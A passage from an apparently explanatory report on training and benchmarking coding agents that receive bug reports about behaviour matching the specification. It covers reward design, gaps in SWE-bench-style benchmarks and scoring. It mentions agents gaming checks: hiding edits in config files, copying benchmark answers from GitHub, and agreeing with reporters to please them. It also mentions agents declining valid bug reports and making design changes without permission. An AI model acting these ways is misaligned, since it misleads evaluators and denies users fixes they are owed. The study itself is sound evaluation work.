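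The rewards should also lead the agent to act sensibly when it is unsure. Suppose it has ruled out everything except a real defect and conforming behaviour, and the probability of a defect is d. If its patches always work, the expected reward is 3d − 2 for changing the code, 1 − 2d for declining, and 0.2 for referring. Declining is therefore best when d is below 0.4, changing the code is best when d is above about 0.73, and referring is best in between. The agent needs to be more confident to change the code than to decline, as in the rounding example.

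After a referral, the agent should receive the full reward of 1 only if it does what the maintainer decides. If the maintainer approves a new specification, the agent has to update the code, tests and manual together. Questions to the reporter can carry Sun and colleagues' small penalties for effort, but a question about the reporter's purpose has to count as answerable.

The agent shouldn't be able to guess the right response from the wording of a report. To prevent this, training can pair the same report with two versions of a repository, one whose manual requires the behaviour and one whose manual forbids it. Xu and Wu reversed the conflicts in a similar way in their experiment on outdated instructions. Simulated reporters should also insist equally often in all four groups, so that the agent can't use insistence as a clue. In some cases, they should add a new fact that changes the answer,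 or the agent will learn to ignore every reply. The reporter's satisfaction should not count towards the reward, because the agent could satisfy the reporter just by agreeing.

Unwanted changes can be hard to detect. When Gloaguen and colleagues measured needless edits, they ignored comments, tests and files without a code suffix. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but an agent trained with the same check could learn to change the rounding rule in a configuration file, where the check would miss it. A stricter check would also run the software before and after the agent's work and compare the results. For refusals, a program can check that the passage the agent cites exists, and a person can review a sample of refusals to see whether the cited passages support the explanations.

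A first experiment can be small, since Trinh and colleagues saw gains from 120 tasks. With the shares above, that many tasks would include 48 conforming reports, about half as many as Ran and colleagues found. Genuine examples of faulty specifications would be harder to collect, because somebody has to find reports whose outcome changed months or years later.

If 40% of the reports in training concern behaviour that matches the specification, the agent might also learn to assume that share for every project. The real share differs a lot between projects, so it should vary between training repositories, and the agent should have access to each project's earlier reports. The agent could then learn to estimate the share for a new project from its earlier reports.

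## Testing whether an agent handles these reports well

Anyone who trains an agent this way needs to test what it learned. The best-known benchmarks for coding agents can't test this because their task selection rules exclude works-as-designed reports.

### What SWE-bench leaves out

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept 2,294, or about 2.5%. They kept a pull request only if:

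- maintainers had merged it
- it resolved a GitHub issue
- it changed the project's test files
- at least one test failed before the change and passed after it
- the project installed and ran without errors

A report that a maintainer closes by quoting the manual never becomes a task, because there is nothing to merge. A report that only leads a maintainer to improve the manual doesn't qualify either, because new wording doesn't make a failing test pass. *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), a survey, describes these datasets as usually built with the same filters.

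A benchmark built by these rules also gives a one-sided picture of design disputes, because it contains only those that the people who wanted a change eventually won. In 2013 the rules would have excluded Wecker's report about midnight. After Peterson's commit in 2014 they could have admitted it, because the four assertions he reversed fail on the old code and pass on the new. An agent given the report as a task would then succeed only by making midnight true immediately, and Tim Peters's 2012 reply would score zero.

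Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that an empty patch fails all 642 of their tasks, so an agent that declines to change the code scores nothing on them, even if its reasons are good. Jiang and colleagues object that existing benchmarks give no credit for avoiding unnecessary changes. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) used much the same rules as SWE-bench to collect 32,079 training tasks in 20 programming languages.

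### Filters for unclear issues

Later benchmarks also removed or rewrote issues that were hard to understand. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. Badertdinov and colleagues had three language models judge each issue and kept only those that all three rated clear enough to implement. For SWE-Bench Pro, people added written requirements to each issue instead.

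These filters are fair if the aim is to measure coding skill, since an agent shouldn't fail for not guessing a hidden requirement. But they remove the reports where a good engineer would ask a question first. If a complaint contradicts the manual, a reviewer may well see two reasonable readings and reject it as unclear. Added requirements settle the dispute before the agent starts. For this reason, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends treating an original issue and a curated specification as different test conditions.

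Lieret and colleagues excluded such cases. They instructed the model judges to reject changes that "merely tighten or restate behavior that was already correct", changes that only add a warning, and new checks that refuse input the code used to handle in a well-defined way. The rejected candidates could be a good place to look for design disputes.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

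OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for other reasons. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. There may be more flaws in the problems they didn't audit.

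The most common flaw was a test that only one particular implementation could pass. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name did not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved one Django task that required a parameter the issue didn't mention, and its written reasoning included the approximate Django version that introduced the parameter.

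OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but soon withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. Dan and colleagues have since repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the revised set.

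Both problems would also spoil a test of works-as-designed reports. An agent that judged a report correctly would be marked wrong if the label was wrong, and a model that had memorised how a dispute ended could pass without using any judgement.

### What existing tests reward

Several tests, most of them already discussed, cover situations that resemble a works-as-designed report. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds another, in which a simulated user makes a small, mistaken edit to the code while the agent is working on it.

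| Test | Situation | What the agent can do | What it scores for | Is leaving the code alone right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE | Missing information | Ask, then change the code | Passing hidden tests; in a second experiment, asking only when necessary | Never |
| HiL-Bench, from Trinh and colleagues | Missing, ambiguous or contradictory information | Ask, then change the code | Passing hidden tests; precise questions that find the gaps | Never |
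| TiGanEval, from Liu and colleagues | Partial or mistaken user beliefs | Investigate, ask, change the code and submit up to four times | Meeting five hidden requirements | Never |
| SWE-Touch, from Tan and colleagues | A mistaken edit by the user | Keep, replace or adapt the edit | Passing the full test suite | Never |
| FixedBench, from Gloaguen and colleagues | A bug that somebody has already fixed | Change the code or leave it | An empty patch, not counting tests and documentation | Always in the main task, never when the earlier fix was faulty |
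| CAVE-Bench, from Mao and colleagues | False blame for a later failure | Change the work, keep it or ask for evidence | Work that still passes a replay of later events; rejecting the blame and citing evidence | Always |

In most of these tests, an agent can follow one fixed policy about editing and be right every time. The first four never penalise an agent for editing, and in CAVE-Bench an agent that never edits does no damage. FixedBench is the exception, but it doesn't score questions.

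The closest existing test is a set of coding scenarios from Parikh in which a user contradicts the repository's documentation. Fourteen agent configurations each ran six scenarios three times, though some of the scenarios tested other kinds of honesty. The score depends on whether the agent goes along with the user without mentioning the contradiction, not on whether it asks a good question or asks someone who could change the documented rule.

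Searches of the preprint server arXiv up to 6 December 2026 found no test that gives an agent a bug report about behaviour that matches the specification and lets it choose whether to ask a question, make the change or decline. Such a test may exist elsewhere, or inside a company.

### Passing tests without a decision

A small 2026 experiment suggests that adding more hidden tests would not fill this gap. Coding agents were asked to support a new priority, "expedite", in a program with a returns queue and a warehouse queue. Both queues used the same function to interpret priorities. An agent could add the new priority to the returns queue alone, or to the shared function, which would also change the warehouse queue.

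The task had three versions. In one, the ticket and a policy file limited the new priority to returns. In another, they approved it everywhere. In the third, nothing in the ticket or the repository settled the matter, and the designer's policy required the agent to ask one question and stop.

Agents made the right choice in all 18 runs where the repository settled the matter. In the nine runs where it didn't, five agents asked and stopped. The other four changed the code without asking, and all four passed every test, including the original tests in a clean copy of the project. Two changed only the returns queue, and two changed the shared function. These two solutions treat the warehouse differently, so they can't both be what the owners wanted. The tests couldn't distinguish them because nobody had decided how the warehouse should behave.

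The experiment used one invented task and very few runs. The three agent configurations asked one, one and three questions in three runs each, but they differed in both model and software, so these results don't show which model is better. The task was also a feature request rather than a bug report, and asking first was the designer's own rule. Still, the result shows that a test suite can't measure whether an agent had permission to make a design choice.

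### Building a proper test

A test should restore the repository, its dependencies and its tracker to the day somebody filed the report. It should remove later commits, because they may contain the answer, but keep earlier ones. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed both the commit history and the ready-made environment from FixedBench, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone fell from 65.0% to 50.0%. In the original setting, the model checked the history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone and in 31.4% of the runs where it edited needlessly.

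The agent should receive the report as first written, without the comments or the closing label. It should also have no internet access, because it could find the real thread by searching. A frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved in SWE-Bench Pro, and it still solved only 237 of them when Dan and colleagues blocked the site. An offline copy of the tracker up to the report date would still let the agent read earlier issues.

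Blocking internet access doesn't stop a model from recalling a bug report's discussion thread from its training data. Researchers can check for this by giving each model the report alone and asking how the dispute ended. Recent reports are less likely to be in the training data, but maintainers haven't had time to reverse their decisions on them.

Several people should label each case, using only the material that the agent will see. They should record separately whether the behaviour matches the specification, whether the evidence justifies a change, and who would have to approve one, because a single label loses most of this information. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) uses 428 reports that people labelled as a bug in the project, a bug from outside it, or not a bug. These labels are enough to test a classifier, but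 "not a bug" doesn't specify whether an agent should explain the behaviour, ask a question or pass the complaint on.

The labels also need an independent check. When engineers revised an instruction in SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues had another engineer solve the task from the new text alone, and kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Similarly, someone who hasn't seen the labels could handle the report in the agent's place. If a careful person chooses a response that the labels count as wrong, the case needs review.

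Each works-as-designed report should be paired with a similar report of a real defect, ideally about the same part of the same project and in the same tone. Otherwise, an agent that stubbornly declines every report will seem to have good judgment. Bui found that Gemini 3.5 Flash, when instructed to stand firm, left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports that arrived in the middle of unfinished work. With a written record of its claims, it attempted a fix for all 11 reports. A pair should count as correct only if the agent handles both reports well, so that an agent that always patches or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random averages 25%.

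The test should also include decisions that maintainers later reversed, labelled according to what people could know at the time. The midnight report provides two cases. In February 2012 the agent should decline and quote the manual, and in March 2014, after more complaints, it should refer the question to the maintainers. A test that used only the tracker's final label, "fixed", would mark the 2012 answer wrong.

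The reporter and the maintainer need separate simulators. The simulated reporter should know what happened to them and what they were trying to do. The simulated maintainer should know the design history and the decision. If one model played both, an agent could get the maintainer's approval by asking the reporter. Neither simulator should see the labels. In SWE-Touch, the simulated user controls only the wording of its messages and never sees the correct fix or the grading tests, a good design for both roles.

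Both simulators should be available in every case, including the obvious defects. At first, only the unsettled version in the ticket experiment had a tool for asking questions, which would have revealed the answer. A reviewer noticed this before the scored runs, and the designer added the tool to all three versions.

### Scoring 100 mixed reports

Paired reports show whether an agent can tell the cases apart, but a real tracker contains them in unequal numbers. Suppose a project receives 100 reports:

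- 70 describe real defects that the agent should fix.
- 20 describe intended behaviour, and the agent should decline and explain.
- 10 need a decision, so the agent should ask the maintainers. They would approve a change in 4 of these and refuse it in 6.

Losses are the same as in the rounding example, with 20 for an unwanted change, 5 for a wrong refusal and 1 for a question. For simplicity, every patch for a real defect works, and every question gets a correct answer that the agent follows.

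The discriminating agent makes some mistakes. It fixes 60 of the defects, declines 6 and asks about 4. Of the 20 reports about intended behaviour, it declines 16, changes the code for 2 and asks about 2. Of the open cases, it asks about 8, makes an unwanted change for 1 and wrongly declines 1.

| Agent | Right responses | Average of the three success rates | Unwanted changes | Wrong refusals | Questions | Total loss |
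|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always patches | 70 | 33% | 26 | 0 | 0 | 520 |
| Always declines | 20 | 33% | 0 | 74 | 0 | 370 |
| Always asks | 10 | 33% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Discriminates | 84 | 82% | 3 | 7 | 14 | 109 |

Always patching has the highest total loss of the four policies, even though it is far more accurate than always declining and not much less accurate than discriminating between reports. Averaging the success rates for the three kinds of report reduces this mismatch, because every policy that responds the same way to all reports then scores 33%.

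Always asking has the smallest loss because each question counts as only one unit, even when the maintainers get 100 of them. If each question counts as two units, the agent that always asks loses 200 and the discriminating agent loses 123. The discriminating agent has the smaller loss once a question counts as more than about 1.1 units. Test designers should therefore include an agent that always asks as a baseline, and weight each question according to how many they expect the maintainers to get.

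The ranking also depends on the project. Suppose each unwanted change is easy to reverse and counts as a loss of 5, while each unfixed defect counts as a loss of 20. An agent that always patches then loses 130, and the discriminating agent loses 169 because it rejected six reports of real defects. A published score should therefore include the number of each kind of mistake, so readers can apply loss values that suit their own projects.

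Two existing benchmarks come close to this kind of scoring. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) measures how often agents fix real bugs (sensitivity) and how often they leave already-fixed code alone (specificity). It also separates agents that submit an empty patch from those that run out of steps. A test of works-as-designed reports needs the same distinction, because an agent that crashes leaves the code unchanged without declining the report.

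*DoGBench* (2026) tests agents that maintain documentation, with 205 cases that need a change and 87 that don't. Its overall score combines the quality of the changes with how often the agent correctly leaves the documentation alone. An agent that always edited would make the right decision in 70% of cases, so separate figures for the two types of case are needed here too.

A hundred reports are too few to compare agents that perform similarly. The discriminating agent declined 16 of the 20 reports about intended behaviour, but its true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. A project could use a set of this size to catch an agent that patches everything, but would need several hundred reports about intended behaviour to choose between two good agents.

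### Errors by simulated users

A simulated reporter can invalidate a test case by inventing a single detail. If it cites a tax rule that the real customer never mentioned, the agent should take the complaint to the maintainers, but the test will mark this as a mistake.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the user simulator in TiGanEval gets the user's information wrong. They had it rewrite 30 of its messages five times each and checked the results by hand. Of the 150 new messages, 96% contained exactly the information the user was supposed to have. Even at that rate, a five-message conversation has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, assuming errors are independent.

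The style of a simulated user's messages can affect the results even when the messages are accurate. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) compares a neutral simulated user with a demanding one that finds fault with details. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks with the neutral user. With the demanding user, they solved 25.3% and 22.7% respectively, and their conversations nearly doubled in length. Kimi K2.6 did slightly better with the demanding user. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a ranking of agents based on one user personality could easily change with another.

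Test designers can limit both problems by writing down each person's facts in advance and letting the model choose only the wording. They should run each case with several personalities, including a reporter who never replies, since real reporters often don't. People should also read a sample of the conversations and discard any in which a simulator's error changed the right response. These steps don't show whether real reporters behave like the simulated ones, so the designers could also have people play the reporter in some cases.

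### The limit set by human disagreement

An agent can't be expected to agree with the labels more often than the labels are right. The people who labelled Brave's reports often disagreed about the cause, and a better test would include even more borderline cases.

High agreement can also be misleading. Two reviewers decided separately whether each CAVE-Bench task was ready for release, and agreed on 93.2% of them, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.64. The formula shows why:

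kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 81%. When one verdict applies to most tasks, reviewers will often agree even if they don't look closely. Agreement on the labels in a test of mixed reports needs the same correction for chance if most of the reports are real defects.

Using several labellers helps if their mistakes are independent. If each is right 85% of the time about whether the code should change, the majority of three is right about 94% of the time, and the majority of five about 97%. A perfect agent graded against the majority label of three would therefore score about 94%, and an agent that scored higher would be matching some of the labellers' mistakes.

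In practice the mistakes are not independent, because a report that confuses one careful reader will often confuse the next. It helps to measure the limit directly by having another experienced developer handle the same cases and scoring their work the same way as an agent's. If that developer scores 86%, the difference between agents at 85% and 88% is weak evidence of which has better judgement.

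Labellers should also record why they disagree. If one of them missed a page of the manual, that labeller can read it and label the case again. If they have all read the same evidence and still disagree about whether to decline the report or change the code, the repository probably doesn't settle the question, and the test should give credit for asking the maintainers.
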